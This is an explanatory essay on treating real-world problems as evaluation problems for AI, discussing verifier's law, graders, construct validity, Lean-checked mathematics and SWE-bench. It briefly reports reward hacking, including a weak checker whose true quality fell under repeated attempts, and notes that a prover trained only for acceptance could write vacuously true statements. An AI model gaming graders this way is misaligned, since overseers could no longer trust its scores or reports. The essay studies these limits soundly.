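# Framing real-world problems as evaluation problems: the case for it and what it misses for AI systems

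## The claim that a problem is mostly solved once success can be measured

In AI research, an evaluation, or "eval", is a set of tasks, the conditions under which a system attempts them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. A benchmark is a standard evaluation that researchers run on many systems to compare their scores. For most of the field's history, people used evaluations only to show how good a system was. Developers now also use them to train AI models, by having the models attempt scored tasks many times and making the higher-scoring attempts more likely. By 2025 this worked on such a wide range of tasks that several prominent researchers and company founders concluded that once people can measure success at a task, AI can learn it, so the main work left in applying AI to a real-world problem is to build an evaluation for it.

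This view, which might be called the evaluation framing, is attractive because it turns a vague goal into a task engineers can start on. "Make an AI that is a good lawyer" becomes "raise the score on these 500 legal assignments." Most of the dispute over the framing is about questions like whether a high score on those assignments means the AI is a good lawyer.

### The parts of an evaluation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, illustrates the parts with a simple example, GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The designers want to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer if it is identical to the one on file. Hardly anyone cares about the word problems except as evidence of reasoning, and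 the score is good evidence only so far as the designers chose the problems and the matching rule well.

A system's score depends on the conditions under which it is tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several of these conditions, including the system's settings, the tools it may use and the budget of text or queries it gets. A model with a web browser can score quite differently from the same model without one. For an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools over many steps rather than only answering a question, the score also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build such tests.

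A grader then assigns the score. It may be a program, an AI model that applies written instructions, or a person. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject good answers that take a form nobody anticipated. Models can grade open-ended work, but they cost more, their verdicts vary somewhat at random, and somebody has to check those verdicts against human ones. Human experts are the standard against which other graders are judged, but they are slow and expensive. Open-ended work is usually graded with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that might add points for stating the conclusion clearly and deduct points for an invented citation.

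The grader also needs to check the right thing. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of affairs. A booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

The last step is averaging, where a seemingly minor choice can reverse a reader's impression of the results because AI models vary from one run to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task three times out of four, so its success rate on a single attempt, p, is 0.75. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 98% for three attempts. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is p^k, or about 42% for three attempts and under 6% for ten. A mathematician who needs only one correct proof can use pass@k, but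 pass^k is more relevant to an airline's customers, who need the agent to succeed every time.

### How a test becomes training material

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Given a programming problem, for example, the model might write sixteen different solutions, and a grader runs each one and scores it 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the steps that led to passing solutions become more probable and the steps that led to failures less so. This repeats with new tasks for thousands of rounds, and nobody has to show the model how to solve any of them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, writes in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025) that after enough practice on automatically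 scored mathematics and code puzzles, language models develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

That procedure consists of an algorithm, a model and an evaluation. The evaluation is a test when the model is frozen and its scores are averaged. When the scores are used to train the model, the industry calls the same set-up an RL environment, meaning a simulated workplace or problem with a grader attached. School exams differ because they measure pupils, while most of the teaching happens elsewhere.

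Once a system has trained on a set of tasks, or on similar ones, its score on those tasks is poor evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar tasks. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, gives this as a reason for losing trust in benchmarks. Benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", so labs can build training material that closely resembles them and covers the ground that the tests sample.

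Measurement also has a technical limit, because a model learns from a task only if its attempts differ in score. If all sixteen solutions fail or all sixteen pass, a pass-or-fail grader gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one over another.

### The argument and its authors

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated the premise about technology clearly in the April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, which divides the history of AI in two. In the first half, researchers competed to invent training methods, and benchmarks were secondary. Yao notes that the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the workshop report for its main translation benchmark had about 1,300. In Yao's account, the first half ended when reinforcement learning began to generalise. One recipe (pre-training on enormous amounts of text,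 scale, and letting the model reason before it acts) now handles software engineering, olympiad mathematics and the operation of a computer by mouse and keyboard. A clever method for one task might add 5%, and then the next general model adds 30% without targeting that task. When better methods are this easy to come by, the scarce skill is deciding what to train for and how to tell whether it worked.

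The idea that measurement is enough is a claim about current technology, and Yao's own history shows that it was false recently enough for the people who now make it to remember. Years earlier, OpenAI had tried to turn the digital world into RL environments in projects such as Gym, World of Bits and Universe. The effort produced systems that played the video game Dota and controlled robotic hands, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or navigate the web, and skill in one domain did not carry over to the next. The scored environments already existed, but Yao argues that the systems lacked the general knowledge that models pick up from pre-training on text.

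*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in July 2025 by Jason Wei, whom Yao calls a colleague, starts from the fact that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei observes that in the history of deep learning "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", and that being able to check solutions is the same as being able to build an RL environment. From this, Wei derives verifier's law, which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions.

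- Agreed truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good. A Sudoku meets this condition and a eulogy does not.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds. Wei's counterexample is a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence and which would take years to test.
- Scale: many checks can run at once. A program can check a million Sudokus overnight, but a panel of surgeons cannot review a million operations.
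- Low noise: the verdict tracks real quality closely. One evening's takings are a noisy sign of how well a restaurant cooks.
- Continuous reward: the grader can rank solutions as better and worse. Most benchmarks only pass or fail an answer, and Wei notes that averaging over many examples makes up for this.

The arithmetic of guess-and-check explains much of the optimism. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p and a perfect checker is available, the chance of having at least one correct solution after k attempts is roughly 1 − e^(−pk), according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). A system that is right once in a hundred tries has a 95% chance of at least one correct answer after 300 tries, but without the checker there is no way to tell which answers are right. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that applies this kind of search to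 problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The law needs the words "possible to solve" because no number of attempts helps if p is zero.

Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable by working on it beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to mark, and a good set of test cases lets people check code without reading it. This turns an observation about puzzles into a programme of work, since it suggests that people can build verifiability.

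Wei points out that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the evidence comes almost entirely from tasks that were easy to check. It supports the claim that AI solves such tasks, but it can hardly show that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to how hard they are to check, because it includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

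Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computing. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to predict which jobs computers would take over should have asked which ones a programmer could specify as a fixed procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping. The question now is which jobs a machine can practise. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). The last two overlap with Wei's conditions, which all concern checking solutions. Resettability is an addition because it concerns making attempts. A merger between two companies, for example, might be easy enough to judge afterwards, but nobody can run it again. Karpathy writes that where practice is impossible, ability has to come from imitation or lucky generalisation,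 so AI lags at creative and strategic work and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Brendan Foody (2025) argues that models will soon be able to saturate any evaluation, meaning that top systems will score too high for the benchmark to separate them. The main barrier to using agents across the whole economy is then "building evals for everything". In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, Foody (2025) adds an argument about costs. Filing a tax return is a recurring expense, whereas teaching a model to file returns is a one-time expense. On this view, professionals will stop repeating their analyses and spend their time building environments and correcting agents.

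Foody runs Mercor, a company that sells evaluations, expert labour and training environments. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to figures from Foody in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), and most of its work so far has been for the leading AI labs. Foody therefore has a financial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong. If anything, the labs' spending is modest evidence for it, since companies do not pay such sums for something they could easily make themselves. But the spending does not show that graders are the scarcest thing the labs need.

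Yao had come to a similar slogan two months before Foody, starting from the complaint that AI had beaten world champions at Go and most people at the bar exam, yet the world, judging by economic statistics, had not changed much. Yao calls this the utility problem and blames the way researchers set up their tests. The agent being tested usually gets its instructions, works without a human and receives a score. A real customer-service agent goes back and forth with the customer, because nobody sends one very long message and waits ten minutes for a complete solution. Tests also assume that tasks are independent. An evaluation with 500 tasks starts each one from a blank slate and averages the results, whereas an engineer at Google gets better at fixing a codebase the longer she works on it. Some newer benchmarks include a person, or a model playing a person, for the agent to interact with. Yao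 thought that academic researchers still lacked proper tests for memory that builds up over a series of tasks.

Yao and Foody both want more evaluations. Foody expects the current training recipe to saturate any evaluation people build, while Yao hopes for evaluations on which the recipe fails, because researchers would then have to invent something new.

### Three claims under one slogan

The evaluation framing runs together three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

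1. In principle, someone could score success at the problem.
2. In practice, someone can build a usable grader for it.
3. Building that grader is the main difficulty left.

Wei's law covers only tasks that people can check easily, and leaves open how much of the world's work is like that. Foody claims that graders are the main difficulty for nearly the whole economy. It is easy to move from Wei's claim to Foody's without noticing, because the reply to anyone who doubts Foody's is that people could surely recognise success at the task.

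That reply is close to trivial, because anyone who prefers some outcomes to others can compare two results and say which is better, and the answer is a grade. If the preferences are consistent, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, then numbers can represent the whole ranking, even if the person can't explain it. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the objection from taste in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler. He summarized Kant as holding that taste is exactly what no rubric captures, and asked what a company is doing when it hires poets to write rubrics. Foody answered that there are other kinds of data. People with taste can repeatedly choose between pairs of responses until the model learns their preferences. Those choices produce scores even if Kant is right about rubrics.

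The claim that success can be scored in principle fails only for problems where the people concerned, given full information and unlimited time, still could not say which of two outcomes was better, or where they ranked the outcomes in opposite ways and accepted no procedure for settling the disagreement. Some public policy problems are like this. The claim holds for most work, but an engineer learns nothing from it about what to build, since even waiting thirty years and asking the patient counts as a grader.

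### What a usable grader has to withstand

A usable grader has to be fast and inexpensive enough to run on thousands of attempts, and its results have to reflect what people wanted from the work. Many readily available checks meet only the first requirement. Wei's example of an easily verified product is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to code, although any layperson can see whether it works. But the layperson sees only that the pages load and the photographs appear, not whether a stranger can read the private messages. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses security as its example of a hard case because code may be fairly easy to write, while proving that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full audit.

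*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls this pattern one-sided verifiability. Running a program on a few known inputs, checking that a document has the required format, or having a model look for errors can show that a solution is bad, but a solution that passes all of these checks may still be bad. Such checks are common and easy to run, and they are still useful, since the paper is about how to train on them. But a good score on them means only that no error has been found yet, not that the solution is correct.

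Disagreement among the judges sets another limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* includes a short proposition that no fixed grader can be perfectly accurate where people differ over the right answer. If seven of ten competent lawyers would accept a memo and three would reject it, a grader that always returns the same verdict on that memo contradicts at least three of them. A grader that accepts the memo might still be a good one to train on, but its designers have sided with the seven, and the score will not show this. Anthropic advises engineers to keep only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This makes the tests clean but removes the parts of a job on which experts differ.

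Even a grader that everyone accepts may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or outcome that its users say it measures. The written part of a driving test has good construct validity for knowledge of road signs but poor construct validity for joining a motorway in heavy rain. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review their 445 benchmarks for construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81% used exact matching in at least part of their scoring. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Some faults are subtle, as with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers. The sample shows that people tend to build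 benchmarks that are easy to mark when they are free to choose, though it ends in 2024 and comes from academic conferences, and commercial evaluations since then may well be better.

A measure can also start out valid and later stop being so. Carro and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff handle the most calls per hour, and begins to pay by the call. Staff soon start cutting callers off, and a high call count becomes a sign of abruptness instead of good work. Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on a grader, with far more attempts. When a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call this reward hacking. Just picking the best-scoring of many attempts is enough to cause trouble. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found that, with a weak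 checker, true quality levelled off in one test domain and fell in another as the number of attempts grew.

Graders can also be too harsh. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark because it found and used a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic said this solution was better for the user than the one the test expected.

Whether a usable grader exists therefore has to be checked for each problem. Evidence against one includes experts who still disagree after careful instructions, real results that arrive too late to guide the work, and intended users who reject high-scoring work. A grader is more likely to be usable if its scores match later outcomes on new cases, including cases handled by systems trained on that grader. Those cases are the hardest test, because a grader's scores can match expert judgement on ordinary work but stop matching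 it once a system has made a million attempts to find whatever scores well.

### Whether the grader is the main difficulty

Karpathy's experiment in March 2026 shows the framing at its best. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how he set a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model, with a fixed time limit for each experiment and a single number to improve. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy concluded that agents can do this for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Here the measure was very nearly the goal itself, because someone who trains models wants faster training, which can be timed directly.

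Other problems have had perfect graders for decades and remain hard despite much effort, which is direct evidence against the third claim. One is *3SAT*, the task of finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which measured how well language models check each other's answers, lists it with Sudoku among the tasks where checking helps most, because a solution can be confirmed quickly. It also notes that solving such puzzles takes exponential time, so the work multiplies with each small increase in size. Improving the grader would not change that.

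The opposite kind of evidence is an evaluation that has been saturated with little practical benefit. Foody describes how Mercor had about 100 people write rubrics for the mistakes a leading agent made while using a software tool. At first everyone could find mistakes, but six months later only 20 people could. The company then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 were finding failures again. Foody takes this as evidence that demand for human evaluators will last. It also shows that the agent still couldn't do most of the job after it had mastered the first evaluation.

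Mercor's co-chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, concedes much the same about public benchmarks. Hiremath told Riley that a model can do well on them and still fail on "the systems, policies and edge cases" of a particular business, so Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each customer. In November 2026, Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows on which nobody had yet evaluated the models, and that every firm has its own way of doing things. If that is right, "building evals for everything" covers a very large amount of work, and much of what is called evaluation would be finding out how each company operates.

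The third claim can become impossible to refute. Suppose a model scores 95% on an evaluation of legal work, but law firms find that they cannot use it. A defender of the framing can always answer that a better evaluation would have included whatever went wrong. Yao's diagnosis of the utility problem leans this way, since it attributes the gap between scores and economic effect to the tests. The diagnosis may be correct. But if every failure in practice counts as a missing test item, the claim that evaluation is the main difficulty amounts only to the claim that success can be scored in principle, which nobody disputed. To make the claim refutable, its defenders have to name the evaluation beforehand, along with the score that would mean the problem is solved. If a model reaches that score without producing the expected benefit, they have to accept other explanations, such as that the firm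 could not give the system access to its records, nobody would take legal responsibility for the output, or the clients wanted a person.

### Four questions to ask of a problem

How far the framing holds for a particular problem depends largely on who decides what is good. In the flight-booking test, the customer gained from the loophole, while the airline that wrote the policy would presumably have preferred that nobody found it, so the grader had to side with one of them. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Foody whether poetry should be judged by ordinary readers, who often prefer the machine's poems, or by experts, who think them worse. Foody said that it depends on the aim, and that researchers and product leaders at the labs have to strike the balance.

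The claim also depends on whether the attempt can be repeated. A chess program can easily start a new game, but a hospital cannot undo a treatment and try another on the same patient for the same illness. Developers can simulate the patient, but then someone has to show that the simulation behaves like real patients.

Foody asks whether students learned from a lesson plan and whether patients got better after medical advice. These are good questions, but they take a long time to answer, so people who build evaluations grade an early sign instead, such as whether a teacher likes the plan or a doctor agrees with the advice. The evaluation's usefulness then depends on how well that sign predicts the later result.

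A score may stop measuring success once a system is trained to raise it. Inspecting the grader can't show whether this will happen, so someone has to train a system on the score, let the score rise, and then compare the system's work with a standard that played no part in the training.

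## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for the evaluation framing because a computer can check a proof with very little risk of error. Mathematicians wanted such checks long before AI could prove anything, because no researcher can personally verify every result her work relies on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013, eases it by checking whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones.

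### How Lean checks a proof

Formalising a proof means rewriting it as code that Lean can check. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a four-line example, a proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

1. `intro h` assumes that p and q are both true and names the assumption h. The goal, meaning what is left to prove, is now "q and p".
2. `apply And.intro` splits that goal into two smaller ones, first q and then p.
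3. `exact h.right` offers the right-hand half of h, which is q, as the proof of the first goal.
4. `exact h.left` offers the left-hand half, p, as the proof of the second.

After each line, Lean works out which goals remain. If someone swapped the last two lines, Lean would stop with an error at the third line, because h.left proves p and the goal there is q. Proofs of research theorems work the same way but can run to millions of lines. They usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already checked in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for using the language.

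The lines produce a complete logical derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks it, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that this design suits AI well because only the kernel has to be reliable. The kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee never to accept a false theorem. But people can export a proof and check it with a separately written program.

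Once mathematicians agree on the formal statement of a theorem, proving it in Lean meets most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task about as well as anything could. Everyone agrees on what counts as a derivation, many computers can check proofs at once, and a proof that Lean accepts is almost never wrong. The speed of checking depends on the size of the proof. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, to look at it. The blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that his computer ran out of memory and that Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

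The condition Lean does not meet is continuous reward, because it rejects a nearly finished proof and a hopeless one alike. Frequent checking partly makes up for this. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work, test them constantly against Lean, and drop whatever reasoning fails. Such a system learns which step went wrong, not just that the whole attempt failed.

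### AlphaEvolve and problems that need solving only once

Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems where every valid answer gets a score. One such problem is packing eleven unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A candidate answer lists the positions and angles of the small hexagons. A short program can check that none overlap or stick out, then measure the larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve repeatedly generates candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them. Wei describes this as "a very clever instantiation of guess-and-check" and says that the hexagon problem meets all five conditions.

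Wei points out that the usual concern about training on the test doesn't apply to a single unsolved problem, where "train=test". If AlphaEvolve finds a better way to pack eleven hexagons, that packing is just as valuable even if the search yields nothing useful for other packing problems. Construct validity is hardly an issue either, since nobody is using the score as evidence of a broader ability.

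However, the problem is to find the smallest possible hexagon, and the program can show only that a packing beats the previous record. Showing that no smaller hexagon would work requires a proof.

### The results of autumn 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Six months later, for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found ten new results for roughly $2,000 of computation in total, then formalised all ten arguments in Lean so that a computer could check them. By formalising them, the model did the kind of preparation that Wei had noted people can do beforehand to make a task easier to verify.

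On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimated that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

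The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because there was a single mistake and more than half of the papers had no code, so a random mistake would probably have affected papers without code. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust the checked papers.

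Later that month, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. The Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that in 2025 Wang and Zahl had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a related problem about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The model's proof covers local smoothing in every dimension and implies the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and the Lean version a day later.

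It is hard to think of a more impressive confirmation of verifier's law than these results, but they don't support the claim that building a grader is the main difficulty. Lean had been around for over a decade before AI systems could do research like this. Mathlib grew in the meantime, but the big change was in the models. Similarly, in the October release, OpenAI published progress on about 9% of the problems it had posed, although a formal proof of any of the others could have been checked in the same way. More attempts might have solved more of them, since most got only one prompt, but that would also have improved the search and not the grader.

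Another October result concerns 3SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believed that the time needed to find a solution must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and hundreds of papers assumed this exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's model disproved it on October 16, and Lean confirmed the disproof a day later. The disproof did not change how solutions are checked, and finding algorithms that are faster in practice still needs much more research.

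### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement is the right one. Buzzard's example is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

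That slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, then every claim about "all" such objects is automatically true, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. If a system were trained only to get proofs accepted and could write its own statements, its training would not discourage it from writing statements like these.

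Xena found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had described the files as formalisations of "many of the proofs" and never claimed that they covered every main theorem, but readers who saw a paper and code side by side could easily assume they did.

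The same question came up in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. A single counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean check covers the disproof, but it doesn't settle everything in the papers.

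An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one easily, but in some fields this has become a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove. But people are then relying on the proof to check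 the statement, as well as on the statement to check the proof.

### Which problems deserve the effort

Lean would accept both a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and a proof that two particular 900-digit numbers add up to a third, because it doesn't measure the importance of a result. A count of solved problems doesn't measure importance either.

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A program can check whether a solution is correct, but according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the group relies on mathematicians' opinions, especially those of its editorial board, to sort the problems into tiers of significance.

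Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team and reviews every problem, said on an Epoch AI podcast that many mathematicians can contribute problems in parallel, with each writing a program to check solutions to their own. "The bottleneck is more in having the idea for the problem," he said. A suitable problem has to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by a program, a combination he admits is "somewhat unnatural". He doesn't think AI systems are very good at finding such problems.

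This is partly what Foody would expect, since the scarce work is in building the evaluation. But the scarce part of that work is thinking of a question worth answering, which is already a large part of what good mathematicians do. The benchmark supplies the questions and tests whether a system can answer them. It also leaves out problems that have no checkable answer, such as finding the right definition of a vague idea or explaining why two distant fields keep producing the same formulas. Formal proofs will widen the range of problems a program can check, because a solution no longer has to be a number or an object with easily tested properties, but they won't help anyone choose between those problems.

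Mathematicians can judge significance at least roughly, as the editorial board does when it assigns tiers. A developer could train a model to predict those tiers, but its scores would only approximate the opinions of a few experts and would be much noisier than Lean's proof checks. Opinions on what matters also change when an obscure result turns out to be useful decades later.

### Whether anyone understands the result

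In September 2026, OpenAI's model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The company had the proof certified in Lean, which Scientific American said "all but guarantees its correctness". Avigad and colleagues agree that there is little doubt about the result, and say that the check was important in this case because the ordinary-language version of the proof is mostly incomprehensible. They also call most of the October papers impenetrable.

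Mathematicians use a proof to find generalisations, connections to other fields and methods they can apply elsewhere, as well as to confirm that a result is true. Avigad and colleagues argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. They give the example of an AI-written formalisation of results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which the company Math, Inc. produced in February 2026 while a team of mathematicians was already formalising the same results. Both versions would have passed Lean's checks, but the team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it.

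OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Three of those experts, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, took on the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped to propose. In an open letter quoted by 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, they say that their involvement does not certify the result and that other people need to be able to reconstruct, question and build on it. Mathematicians advising OpenAI had called the October 6 papers "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. By early November mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*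 reported.

Machine proofs don't have to be obscure. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians understood these results and built on them. AI may also become good at explaining its own proofs. But it is hard to score how understandable a proof is, which is a problem for the evaluation framing. The length of a proof is easy to measure, but the shortest code is often the hardest to read. The amount of later work that uses a proof is a much better sign, but it takes years to appear, so it is slow to verify, like Wei's example of the bison-and-broccoli diet.

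### The olympiad's judges

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, graded proofs long before AI systems entered. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two days and write proofs that can run to several pages. Scientific American reported in 2025 that AI systems had failed badly at such problems until that year. At the 2025 contest, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that this went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was for a benchmark.

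The judges are slower than Lean, and a contest produces only six new problems a year, so nobody could train a model on millions of their verdicts. But they can give three points out of seven for a promising start, which Lean can't. They can also understand a problem without 5,600 lines of definitions. Because they have to follow the argument, they would presumably give a low score to a correct proof that no person could understand.

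A supporter of the framing can fairly say that this shows a usable grader for a task that involves judgement. But the AI developers didn't have to build it. As Epoch notes, people had developed and refined the grading over decades to compare students. By then the judges agreed on what a complete proof is and how many points to deduct for a gap. An engineer who wanted a similar grader for a field without such a tradition would first have to get its experts to agree on similar standards, which is a much bigger job than writing a rubric.

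Lean's kernel, a small piece of software, is useful for research because volunteers spent years adding definitions to Mathlib and checking that they meant what mathematicians thought they meant. According to Buzzard, the AI-written definitions behind Axiom's theorem lack this human checking.

Epoch suggests that evaluators make more use of the ways people already judge one another's work. An AI system might try to win a best-paper award, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. These would be more informative than most benchmarks, at least at first. But experts nearly always agree about the kind of work the olympiad judges were grading, which isn't true of law review articles or short stories. Law review editors and fiction judges also developed their standards on work by people who could submit only a few pieces a year, and those standards might not be reliable for a system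 that had practised on thousands of their past decisions.

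## Software: code that passes the tests and code that is accepted

Programmers also use computers to check their work, but passing a set of tests is a much weaker guarantee than passing Lean's kernel. A Lean proof covers every case of a theorem, while a software test only checks that a program gives the expected result on one input, out of a possibly endless number. Programmers have written such tests for decades to catch mistakes in their own changes, so a huge stock of graders existed long before anyone wanted to train AI on them.

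### How an old bug report becomes an evaluation

A software project keeps its code and a record of every past change in a repository. Someone who finds a bug reports it in a short text called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests to show that the bug is gone. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, review the proposal and may ask for changes or merge it into the official code.

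The benchmark SWE-bench reuses this history. Its designers take an issue that somebody has already fixed and restore the repository to its state just before the fix. An agent receives the repository and the issue, and tries to fix the issue by changing the code. The grader then runs the tests from the original fix, which the agent has not seen, and some older tests that would show whether the agent had broken anything else. For example, if a function for calculating averages crashes on an empty list, a hidden test might call it with an empty list and check for a certain error message, while the older tests check that it still averages ordinary lists correctly. The best-known version, described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, has 500 such tasks from 12 Python projects.

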